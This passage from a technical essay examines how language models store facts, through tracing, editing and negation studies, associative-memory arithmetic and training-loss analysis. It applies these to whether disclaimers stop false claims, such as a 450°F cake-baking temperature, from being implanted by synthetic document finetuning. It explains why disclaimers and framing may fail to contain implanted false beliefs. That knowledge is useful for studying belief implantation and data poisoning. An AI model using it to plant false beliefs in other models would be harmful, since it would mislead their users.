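Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) give a more sharply different account in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They studied prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", mainly in the smallest version of GPT-2, and checked their findings in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In their account, attention heads carry "France" itself to the last token, where a deep MLP layer converts it into "Paris", much as a function would. The two accounts overlap, because one of the heads that carried the country could already map some countries to their capitals.

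Where the model retrieves the attribute matters for framing. If it does so at the subject's position, later words cannot affect the retrieval. If it does so at the last token, the vector there may already contain information from the whole prompt, including a denial or an attribution. An MLP layer at that position could in principle learn to produce different answers for "the capital of France" and "the capital of France in the novel". Lv and colleagues did not test such prompts.

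Models probably use more than one of these routes. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports several equivalent mechanisms across the layers that process the subject's tokens, so no single unbroken block of layers is responsible for retrieval. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that how concentrated a relation's features are in individual heads depends on how specific the relation is, judged by the range of answers it allows. Findings about one type of fact, such as capitals, may therefore not apply to another, such as oven temperatures.

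### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact does not work best at the place in the model where tracing locates it. Editing should work best there if tracing shows where the model stores the fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew through the model's MLP layers. Many traces pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods usually change. The paper then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

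ROME's high success rate could account for part of this. Its average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, other editing methods (including a restricted form of finetuning) and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

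Hase and colleagues think that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to do so. Information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it undermines treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Hase and colleagues still think tracing helps show which vectors carry a fact while the model runs, and they credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token. They tested short English prompts on models no larger than GPT-J, so larger models may behave differently.

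Given this result, tracing the "450" in an implanted claim to a certain layer does not show that finetuning changed that layer, since the adapters in these experiments can alter many layers at once. It also does not show where an attempt to remove the claim would work best.

### How a model processes "not"

Negation is the simplest framing, and researchers have recently begun to trace it as they trace facts. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that negation doesn't fit the additive account. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" can each add to the score of "Italy" independently. But in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "not" favours no particular animal. Its effect depends entirely on the word it applies to, so the model has to combine the two.

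Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, which changed the right answer. Six open models preferred the right answer for 92–97% of the plain prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. For example, a model might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding the negation did shift the model's preference toward the new right answer in 95–98% of pairs, but often not far enough to make it the preferred answer.

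The researchers then traced the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the early layers, attention carries "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell from the vector at that word whether the prompt was negated. Around layer 14, attention heads bring a combined representation to the last token. For "not gas", their output favours "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favours "America". The researchers found such replacement concepts among the most favoured tokens of at least one layer in more than 80% of examples, and signs that the layers were suppressing the negated concept itself in just over 30%. MLP layers from about layer 17 to layer 25 then raise the score of the final answer.

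Other attention heads work against this process. In the middle and late layers, they favour words commonly associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". Blocking the late attention layers from drawing on the rest of the prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. The higher figures come from the best cut-off layer in each model, so they probably overstate the gain from a cut-off chosen in advance. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped early in pretraining and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut of favouring associated words forms early.

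Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city but Madrid would be an acceptable answer. After answering the plain question correctly, models gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

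Yoon and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, most of the negation signal first goes to the words that specify the type of answer ("the capital of"), and from there affects the last token in the middle layers. Attention heads at the last token then attend less to "Spain", while certain MLP neurons raise the scores of a few favoured alternatives, such as "Paris". The negation mainly reduces how much information the last token takes in from "Spain", and hardly changes the information itself.

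When the model fails on a negated prompt, the same changes occur but are smaller. The share of attention that one important head gave to "Spain" and similar tokens fell from 36.3% in plain prompts to 8.6% in negated ones when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Doubling the change in the selected MLP neurons corrected about 41% of the failures. Yoon and colleagues also trained the model to make larger corrections when it was more confident, and the rate of changed answers on five benchmarks outside the training data rose from 47% to 85%.

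Zhou and colleagues found that models process negation mostly by building a representation of the negated phrase, while Yoon and colleagues found that models mostly weaken retrieval of the original answer and give a default answer instead. Differences between their prompts may explain much of this disagreement. "Not a gas" describes a meaningful category, which a model can represent as solids and liquids, but "not the capital of Spain" could refer to almost any city. Both teams found that a model can register a negation and still give the affirmative answer, because the original association is stronger.

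*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the smallest GPT-2's sensitivity to negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. The evidence is weaker because disabling these heads reduced sensitivity on the researchers' own sentences but slightly increased it on an outside benchmark.

All three studies tested a "not" that was in the prompt. A model finetuned on "Cakes are not baked at 450°F" can run the same process while it reads that sentence in training, but a later question about sponge cake contains no negation to start the process, so the weights would have to supply the signal. None of the studies trained a model on negated facts and then asked plain questions, so they don't show whether training can store such a signal. The affirmative association is strong even when the question contains "not", which suggests that a remembered negation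 would need to be strong to overcome it.

### Where a qualifier might be held

The facts in the recall studies are all triples of subject, relation and attribute. A sentence such as "According to a novel, cakes are baked at 450°F" has a fourth part, a qualifier that specifies where the claim holds. The datasets don't include qualifiers and none of the researchers varied them, so the studies don't show that a model is unable to store one.

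The model might store a mark of fiction in its representation of the subject. Quahog, the cartoon town, exists only in fiction, so early layers could add "fictional" to its name as an attribute that applies to everything else the model recalls about the town. This wouldn't work for cakes, because most of what a model knows about cakes is true, and marking the subject as fictional would cast doubt on all of it. The model would need to attach the mark to the link between cakes and 450°F.

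The last token is another candidate. The transplants by Fierro and colleagues show that its vector can combine a relation with another condition, the language, before the model extracts the attribute. A phrase such as "in the novel" in a user's question might work the same way. If the question has no such phrase, the model would need to have learned that the answer "450" applies only in the novel.

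Researchers could test these possibilities by repeating the experiment proposed earlier for disclaimers, but attributing half of the new claims to a novel. If the finetuned model could tell which claims were attributed to the novel, they could run causal tracing on questions that mention it, adding noise to the words that name the novel and leaving the subject intact. The vectors whose restoration brings back the right answer would show where the model combines the qualifier with the claim.

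## Why a stored association may not depend on its context

In the training documents, a disclaimer always came before the word "cake", but a user's question about sponge cake has no disclaimer. Whether the claim carries over to the question depends on how much the model's internal vectors for "cake" differ between the two cases. A simple model of memory describes this dependence exactly.

### A matrix as a memory

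An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Researchers often treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea that Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, credit to work by Anderson and Kohonen in 1972. The vector that enters W is the key k, and the vector that leaves it is the value v:

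W k = v

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), a method for editing facts, takes the key k from the last token of the subject's name. For "Chrome", k encodes the browser, and the value v encodes a relation and its attribute, such as "developed by Google".

Training updates to W tie each new value to the key present at the time. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the direction that raises the loss fastest. The gradient with respect to W is g kᵀ, so a training step with learning rate η adds −η g kᵀ to W. If a value v that favours "450" would lower the loss, the added term is roughly proportional to v kᵀ. When a later prompt produces a different key k′, that term contributes v multiplied by the overlap k·k′, which has its full effect if k′ is identical to k and is zero if the two are perpendicular.

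### The cake claim as a worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Let s be a unit vector for what "cake" contributes to the key, and q a perpendicular unit vector for what the disclaimer contributes. Suppose the key during training is k = s + 0.3q, which has a squared length of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. Training at this key until the matrix returns v adds

ΔW = v kᵀ / 1.09

The user's question contains no disclaimer, so it produces the key s. Since s·k = 1, the matrix returns v/1.09, or 92% of v. If the disclaimer's share of the key were 2 instead of 0.3, the squared length of k would be 5 and the subject alone would return only 20% of v. For a share c, the matrix returns 1/(1 + c²) of v.

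A matrix whose output depended on the disclaimer would return v at k and zero at s, so it would have to map q to v/0.3, or about 3.3v. This matrix would fit the training documents just as well. It would also be no more complex, since both changes have rank one and would fit in the smallest possible adapter. But every training step at k adds a multiple of kᵀ, which changes the outputs at s and q in a fixed ratio of 1 to 0.3. Training can change that ratio only if it also includes examples of the bare subject with a different answer.

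If a second subject must return a different value w under the same disclaimer, the matrix would have to map q to both 3.3v and 3.3w, which is impossible. So a linear memory whose keys are sums like this can't store two different claims under one disclaimer and also return nothing when either subject appears without it. To do that, it would need a part of the key that appears only when a particular subject and the disclaimer occur together.

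Rewording the disclaimer from document to document would make the leak worse. The table compares one fixed disclaimer with ten equally common ones whose contributions are all perpendicular. It assumes that training makes the smallest change to W that fits every document.

| Disclaimer's share of the key | Returned by the bare subject, one disclaimer | Returned by the bare subject, ten disclaimers |
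|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 20% | 71% |

The keys all share only the subject, so most of the association becomes tied to it. Real disclaimers with similar meanings probably overlap, which would reduce the effect.

The same arithmetic may explain why a disclaimer might weaken only egregious claims. Let M be the margin by which the original model's score for 350°F exceeds its score for 450°F, and let m be the margin by which the finetuned model favours 450°F when the disclaimer is present. Training has to shift the balance by M + m at the key k, and 1/(1 + c²) of that shift reaches the bare subject. The model then favours 450°F for the bare subject only if m is greater than c²M. With c = 0.3, this condition holds unless M is more than about 11 times m. A plausible claim has a small M and easily meets the condition, whereas an egregious one may not. This matches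 the pattern Slocum and colleagues found in Llama, but it is an untested inference, and it fits poorly with Penman's result that a fiction label made no difference to the claim about Ed Sheeran.

### How far context moves the key

The model predicts that leakage depends on how much the disclaimer changes the key. To test this, researchers could run the same document with and without its disclaimer, record the key at the last token of "cake" each time, and calculate k·k′/|k|², where k is the key with the disclaimer and k′ the key without it. They could then check whether this number predicts belief after finetuning across different claims and disclaimers.

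No study found so far has measured this for disclaimers. The closest measurement is in an appendix to *SUIT*. Park, Kim and Jo paired each of two entities with each of two contexts, such as "in the news article" and "during the committee meeting". They placed the context before the name, where it could affect the key. Across 1,000 such sets, they compared how far the key moved when the context changed and when the entity changed. In the part of the key space that best distinguishes entities, the average squared distance was 2.79 when the context changed and 18.09 when the entity changed. In the rest of the space, the figures were 0.42 and 4.52.

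If the two contexts' contributions are perpendicular to each other, and the two entities' contributions are too, the first pair of figures implies that context's share is about 0.39. The bare subject would then return 87% of a value stored in context. But these contexts were short and neutral. A warning that the text is false might move the key further, or it might have less effect because it often comes hundreds of tokens before the subject.

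Yoon and colleagues found that "not" hardly alters the information at the subject, which suggests that the change is small. Its size probably also depends on the layer. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that a word's vectors in different contexts were less similar in higher layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. A disclaimer may therefore affect the key more in upper layers than in the early and middle layers where tracing studies place most enrichment of the subject.

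Context can also strongly affect other internal vectors. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, while generic information is mostly unaffected. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures how added context changes the angle and length of the vector that separates true statements from false ones. Neither study measures the subject key. A model could represent a whole statement as false while it processes the disclaimer, yet store the claim at a key that has barely changed.

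Knowledge editing provides an accidental test of the model's prediction. ROME, the method that rewrites a fact in one layer, averages the subject's key over several random prefixes to make the edit work in different contexts. Its update, in the form given by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, is

ΔW = (v* − W k̄)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ k̄)

where k̄ is the averaged key, v* is the new value, and C summarises the keys of existing knowledge. If C is the identity matrix and W initially returns nothing for k̄, this is the formula from the cake example.

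Yang and colleagues studied edits that had wrecked a model. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all of these edits involved a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, where the key is very different from its usual form. The original software had mixed keys with and without prefixes, so they corrected it to use prefixed keys throughout. This stopped the damage, but when the question had no prefix, the edited model gave the new answer in only 5% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. Adding a random prefix to the question raised both figures to 100%. In ordinary cases, where a prefix changes the key much less, edits made with prefixed keys usually worked more than 90% of the time on questions without a prefix.

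So an association can fail to carry over when context changes the key enough, as the model predicts. But the large change here is specific to the first position, so it is weak evidence about how the prefix's meaning affects the key. Llama 3 and many other models start every input with a special token, so the subject is never in that position.

Context can also affect the answer without changing the subject key. When Park, Choi and colleagues put sentences before a question about an edited fact, success fell from 90.9% to as low as 69.1%. It fell most when the sentences contained distinctive words related to the original answer. For example, after an edit changed Tim Cook's employer to Amazon, an earlier mention of the iPhone drew the model's attention and led it to answer "Apple" again. A disclaimer in the prompt could affect the answer in the same way.

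### Attention to uninformative context

The worked example treats the disclaimer's share of the key as fixed, but training can change it. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, analysed this mathematically in a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Their training sentences have a context token, an end marker, a subject, a relation and an answer. The context token carries no information about the answer, but its vector is about √d times as long as the others, where d is the number of dimensions. Unless attention filters it out, it dominates the MLP's input.

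Xu and Chen proved that, under certain conditions, attention to the context token falls to at most 1/d within the first two training steps. The subject and relation receive similar amounts of attention, and the MLP layer learns to produce the answer from them. With d = 10,000, the context token gets no more than 0.01% of the attention. Even with its longer vector, it adds only about 0.01 to the MLP's input, while the subject adds at least about a third.

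They then finetuned the model on questions that contain a subject and a question marker but no context token. They proved that the finetuned model can answer questions about facts it learned in pretraining, including facts the finetuning questions never mention. This gives a mathematical example of an association learned in one context and recalled without that context.

The proof also shows when recall fails. Suppose a relation has R equivalent phrasings, such as "was born in" and "comes from", that pretraining presents each common fact in K of them, and that finetuning asks about F of these facts. If F is large enough relative to R, the error on the remaining questions is at most

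R · exp(−F K² / (2R²))

Suppose R = 20 and F = 800. The bound on the error rate is then below one in a billion with K = 5, but about 7.4 with K = 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Varied phrasing makes the stored facts easier to retrieve in the question format. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends.

A disclaimer that appears on every synthetic document resembles the context token if the disclaimer doesn't help predict the answer. However, no context in Xu and Chen's data changes the correct answer, so the proof doesn't show that attention would ignore a context that did.

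Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied a task that requires context. A prompt might pair Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then ask about Marie Curie. The model must infer that the relation is nationality and retrieve the matching fact from its weights. The researchers built an MLP memory containing the facts, froze it, and finetuned only the attention layer.

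Attention provably learns to use the example pairs to identify the relation. The number of training sequences required grows very slowly with the number of stored facts, and in the experiments eight sequences were often enough. But the training data named the relation as an intermediate step, and without that step this model could not exceed an accuracy of one third.

The two analyses suggest that attention uses context only when doing so improves predictions. In Huang and colleagues' task, the useful context is still in the prompt at test time. Their result therefore supports the idea that a model could learn to answer differently when a user mentions a novel, but not that a disclaimer seen in training would still affect its answers when the prompt leaves it out.

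### When earlier text becomes part of the key

A model's recall of a fact does sometimes come to depend on context. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including the person's birth date, university and employer. The researchers then finetuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

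When each person had one biography and the facts were always in the same order, a model could predict the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy while reading the biography. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the untested half. Much of that accuracy came from birth dates, which came straight after the name and were correct 33% of the time. A larger model that had seen each person 1,350 times still failed. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

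To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear classifiers to predict each fact from the model's final layer at various points in the biography. With a single biography per person, the employer classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was right almost 100% of the time. The model had linked the employer to the preceding facts instead of to the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly every fact as soon as the name appeared.

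In associative-memory terms, the key contains whatever stays the same each time the model has to produce the value. Varying the biographies leaves only the name in the key. The synthetic documents about cakes also vary in wording and structure, which should tie "450" to cakes rather than to any particular article. This may help explain why Slocum and colleagues found weaker belief in an egregious claim after repeating a small set of documents.

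The disclaimer, by contrast, stayed the same across the documents in each of their main runs, so varying the rest of the text would not remove it from the key. The biography results therefore don't rule out a key that includes the disclaimer, but they show that the disclaimer would need to make up a substantial share of the key for the claim to depend on it. An experimenter could test this by training on either one document or many varied ones, all with the same disclaimer, and then asking about the claim with and without the disclaimer in the prompt.

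### Which facts new learning can build on

The overlap between keys should also determine how a new association spreads from one subject to another. If the keys for Paris and Munich share a component for "in Europe", a value stored for Paris should partly appear for Munich. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

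They took 70 relations that the models had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Every place in Europe might get "crab", and every place in Asia "zebra". They finetuned the models on some of the places without explaining the rule, then tested them on others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris could answer correctly for Munich only by using what it had learned about the two cities in pretraining.

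Before finetuning, the researchers also measured how well a linear classifier could read each original answer from the subject representation. This measure correlated with success on the new relation at 0.87 to 0.92 across relations within each model. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the number of subjects and answers, how often the subjects occurred in pretraining text, and how well the original model recalled the relation. Recall alone correlated less strongly with success, at 0.63 to 0.74.

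The mistakes followed a similar pattern. When a finetuned model gave the wrong animal for a city, the researchers converted the animal back into its continent. That continent was among the classifier's top three answers for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. It was among the original model's own top three answers for 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

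These results fit an associative memory that reads linear features of the subject, but they are correlations, so they don't show that linear readability causes the spread. Mehri and Schütze presented the new facts as part of a novel to avoid teaching false facts about the world. Their test questions also mentioned the novel, so the results don't show whether the models dropped the framing. A simple extension would be to ask the finetuned models for a city's emblem without mentioning the novel.

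A disclaimer can be linearly readable and still be ineffective. In the cake example, a classifier could detect the disclaimer's share of 0.3 perfectly, since no other part of the key points in that direction, but the subject alone would still return 92% of the value. Researchers need to measure the size of the disclaimer's contribution as well as whether a classifier can read it.

### Where the linear model breaks down

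The percentages in the cake example follow from its assumptions and are not estimates for any real model. The example's most important omission is nonlinearity. W is linear, but its key has already passed through a nonlinear function, so part of the key could respond specifically to "cake" and the disclaimer together. In Huang and colleagues' constructed memory, for example, some units add their inputs and square the sum, which gives 4 when both a subject and its relation are present and 1 when only one is. A unit with a high enough threshold could respond only to the combination. A real transformer can therefore store two disclaimed claims without the contradiction that arises in the linear version, though training may not find this solution.

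Finetuning also changes many layers at once. Updates to earlier layers alter the keys that later layers receive, so the disclaimer's share can grow or shrink during training. Some of the learning may happen at the word just before "450", where the disclaimer's share may be much larger than at "cake". Common optimisers rescale each parameter's step separately, so their updates are not exact multiples of kᵀ.

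The theoretical results rest on similar simplifications. Xu and Chen assume that all token vectors are perpendicular and fix part of the MLP layer in advance. They note that models with many layers and different optimisers may behave in more complicated ways. Huang and colleagues name their specially constructed memory and simplified architecture as the main limitations. Both analyses show how an association can become independent of uninformative context, but experiments are still needed to determine whether this happens to disclaimers in a model with dozens of layers.

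## What the training loss rewards

The cake example shows how a value stored in a linear memory can leak from one key to another, but it assumes that training stores the claim. How strongly a training step stores anything depends on the loss at each token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

### Surprise and the size of an update

A model computes p from a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If z_c is the logit of the correct token, then

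p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

loss = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the loss with respect to z_c is p_c − 1. A training step therefore pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p_c, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Upward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
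| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the model gives "450" a probability of 1%, the push is about ten times as strong as at 90%. The push passes back through the network and sets the scale of g in the weight update −η g kᵀ, so a token the model already gives a high probability changes the weights very little. Common optimisers rescale these updates, but a high-probability token still contributes less than a low-probability one in the same batch.

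The push can't exceed 1, so a claim that starts at a probability of 0.01% gets barely more push than one that starts at 1%, and it has further to go. If each document raises the claim's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to 1 − p, the less likely claim needs nearly twice as many documents to reach 50%. This is why blatantly false claims are harder to implant, as Slocum and colleagues found, even though a surprising token can produce a larger update per document.

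### What a warning changes

The one-sentence warning in the cake experiment has about 20 tokens and is the same in every document, so a model has probably memorized it after a few hundred documents. If the model assigns each of those tokens a probability of 99.9%, the pushes from the whole sentence add up to 0.02. A single claim token at 50% gets a push of 0.5, which is 25 times as large.

The claim's tokens remain hard to predict after a warning that the claim is false, because the warning doesn't specify which false claim will follow. A model that used the warning would put more probability on temperatures other than 350°F, but it would have to spread that probability over 300, 400, 500 and other values. If the warning raised the probability of "450" from 1% to 10%, the push would fall only from 0.99 to 0.90.

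The warning may have a larger effect on how much training remains. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that training continues until the model gives the claim a 90% probability with the warning present, and that the log-odds shift by the same amount when the warning is absent.

| Claim | Before training, no warning | Before training, with warning | After training, with warning | After training, no warning |
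|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 5% | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| Blatantly false | 0.01% | 5% | 90% | 1.7% |

For the blatantly false claim, the warning already removes most of the surprise, and the shift that training adds is too small to make the model believe the claim without the warning. For the plausible claim, the warning removes little of the surprise, so training has to remove nearly all of it. This would produce the pattern in Llama, where warnings weakened belief only in egregious claims. A researcher could check this explanation by measuring the first two columns in the original model. Penman's result for Ed Sheeran is again hard to explain this way, since it fits only if the fiction label barely raised the probability of that very implausible claim.

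The last column is what users see, but the loss doesn't depend on it, because every training document about cakes contains the warning. As with the linear memory, training could separate the two cases only if the data also included text about cake temperatures without the warning.

A detail of the standard SDF recipe suggests that models learn to depend on a prefix when text with the prefix differs from text without it. Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document but not on the web pages, and excluded the tag from the loss. Text after the tag was about the implanted topic, while text without it could be about anything. A model could therefore lower its loss by bringing up the topic only after the tag, which would explain why the tag reduced stray mentions of the claim. These mentions increased when the researchers removed the web pages, and with them the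 contrast. But the models still asserted the claim when asked about it directly without the tag. A random sample of web pages contains few statements about the right oven temperature for a cake, so a model could hardly lower its loss by tying the temperature to the tag.

Practitioners have also used this effect in reverse, dropping the tag so that implanted information would come up more often. The LessWrong post *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes doing this because models recalled the information when asked directly but did not use it in other tests.

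### When the context gives the answer away

A generic warning leaves the claim surprising, but other kinds of context don't. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) studied what happens when the context contains the information a model is supposed to learn. They invented 75 news items, 15 in each of five areas (mathematics, coding, scientific and historical discoveries, records, and world events), and wrote five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each item. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

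They tested Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In plain finetuning, the model learned to state the news when a user asked about its topic. Each news item appeared in 1,024 short conversations built from a handful of requests and reply templates, and the model went through the data four times. Models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after plain finetuning. The two smallest models did poorly even when the news was in the prompt.

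This comparison was biased in finetuning's favor because the researchers tested each run at several points and kept the best result. By the end of training, accuracy with plain finetuning had almost always fallen to zero. Random guessing would score 25%, so these models had probably stopped answering in the required format.

Finetuning worked much better when the model trained on questions and answers that it had written with the news in its prompt. The researchers then inserted an exchange before each question and answer, in which the user asked about the topic and the assistant stated the news. With this change, learning almost disappeared at every model size, and it did so too when the training texts were paraphrases of the news or discussions of its implications. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing.

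They attribute this to a lack of surprise. Without the definition of addiplication in context, "28" is an unlikely answer, and the model can reduce its loss only by storing the definition in its weights. With the definition a few lines above, the model can work out the answer from the context, so the loss is already low. Their evidence is the drop in accuracy. Recording the probability of each answer token in the two formats would test the explanation more directly.

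The model still trained on the news itself despite the inserted exchange, because the loss covered all of the assistant's turns, including the one that stated the news. It got the practice at reciting the news that plain finetuning provides, but lost the practice at using it.

Lampinen and colleagues reached a similar explanation through a different experiment, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their documents described a hierarchy of invented categories, with nonsense words for every noun, verb and adjective. They used a language model to add rephrasings and simple inferences to the documents, then compared training on whole documents with training on each sentence as a separate example. Splitting consistently helped with the expanded documents but sometimes hurt with the originals. The researchers suggest that when one document states a fact in several ways, the model can predict the later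 versions from the first, so it learns less from them. They call this "explaining away".

The same effect should occur within an ordinary synthetic document. If an article gives 450°F five times, the model probably learns most from the first mention, because it can predict the later ones by copying. Splitting the article into sentences would make each mention hard to predict again, but it would also separate the claims from a disclaimer at the top. Developers who split documents to improve learning could unintentionally remove the framing from most of their training examples.

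### Warnings that state the claim

The disclaimer experiments seem to contradict a prediction of contextual shadowing. In their longer preamble, Slocum and colleagues summarised the false world before the article began. This should make "450" easy to predict in the article, much as the answers were in the shadowed conversations, so the model should learn little from the article. Yet it learned plausible claims about as well as it did without a warning.

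The model could have learned the claim from the preamble, but the preamble alone is unlikely to have produced belief as strong as these models showed. In the standard recipe, the researchers describe leaving only the tag out of the loss, so the loss probably covered the preamble too. The model would have predicted the preamble's tokens poorly at first, since nothing before them reveals the claim. But if the wording was the same in every document, the model would soon have memorised it. Plain finetuning in *New News* and the single biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li both suggest that repeated wording teaches a model to recite a statement more than to use it.

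The articles may still have taught enough to compensate. A summary can't predict every supporting detail in 40,000 varied documents, and even the details it does predict still produce a small push. If the preamble kept the probability of the claim's tokens at 90%, 40,000 documents would give about as much total push as 4,000 documents in which that probability stayed close to 1%. Belief typically emerged within that range in Slocum and colleagues' runs. In *New News*, with 1,024 conversations per item seen four times, the same tenfold reduction would leave the equivalent of about 400 conversations seen once. The comparison is rough because the push also shrinks in a run without a preamble as the model learns the claim. But it shows how shadowing could be nearly total in *New News* and hard to see in Slocum and colleagues' experiment.

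Two other experiments by Slocum and colleagues come closer to isolating the role of the loss. In one, they tried to stop models from bringing up the claim unprompted by leaving an opening passage out of the loss (a summary of the document, a question the document might answer, or the first third of the text). Some of these variants weakened belief in the claim. In the other, they trained models on conversations that reinforced the claim. Leaving the user's messages out of the loss, which is normal practice, led to weaker belief than training on both sides. Both results fit the idea that a model learns a claim less well when the claim first appears in text left out of the loss. But leaving text out also reduces the number of tokens the model trains on, which could weaken belief by itself.

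A cleaner test would use the same documents and the same claim-stating preamble in two runs, but include the preamble in the loss in only one. If the model learns the claim mainly from the preamble, belief should collapse in the run that excludes the preamble from the loss.

The loss may also explain why only one instruction prevented implantation across all grades of claim. In that experiment, a system prompt (a block of instructions at the start of a chat) described the false world, called it false and told the model to pretend that it was true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model assigned what it learned to a role it was playing. But the description and the instruction to pretend should also make the false replies easy to predict, much as in the format that caused contextual shadowing. When the researchers put a similar instruction at the top of documents, it weakened belief more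 than the ordinary warnings did but did not fully prevent implantation. Shadowing could explain that difference if the loss covered the preamble in the documents but not the system prompt in the chats. Training on chats with the same description in the system prompt, but no instruction to pretend, would help separate the two explanations.

### Reading compared with training

A person who reads a warning that a document is false, and then reads the figure 450°F in it, can infer that 450°F is probably wrong. This inference resembles a syllogism, and Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models can draw such conclusions from finetuning. Each of their 69 training examples stated two premises about nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." They then tested whether the model preferred "All troff are yomp". Finetuned models did better than chance, but models with the examples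 in their prompt did much better.

The researchers think finetuning succeeded partly where the valid conclusion matched a simple pattern of association. "Cake" and "450" occur together whether a document affirms the claim or denies it, so a model that relied on association would draw the wrong conclusion from a document that denies it.

Putting the data in the prompt does not always work better than finetuning on it. When Lampinen and colleagues used a smaller version of Gemini, finetuning worked better on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model much worse at using its prompt. When the data gave only the parent of a category, so that the model had to infer everything else about the category, prompting worked only slightly better than finetuning.

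Earlier studies had also exaggerated the weakness of finetuning by comparing it with in-context learning in models of different sizes. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, used the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples for both methods. They found that finetuned models can generalise well outside the training domain. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) had models learn the syntax of artificial formal languages. On new strings from the same language, finetuning did better than in-context learning in most models. Performance was also similar across model families with finetuning but varied widely with in-context learning.

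Finetuning is therefore good at teaching a pattern when the training examples contain it, as they do for a formal language. The framing in documents with disclaimers calls for the model to answer a plain question with 350°F, but the documents contain no examples of this behaviour. The model would have to infer it from two statements it saw together in training. The syllogisms call for a similar inference, and the larger Gemini model did much better on them when it read the premises in context than after finetuning.

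Finetuning can also make a model worse at using information in its prompt. When Park and colleagues finetuned models on news, accuracy with the same news in the prompt fell at some point during most runs, though longer training often restored it. They did not identify the cause. If the same thing happens with false claims, a partly trained model might be worse than the original at using a correction in its prompt, but their news items contained no corrections.

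### The reversal curse and the position of a warning

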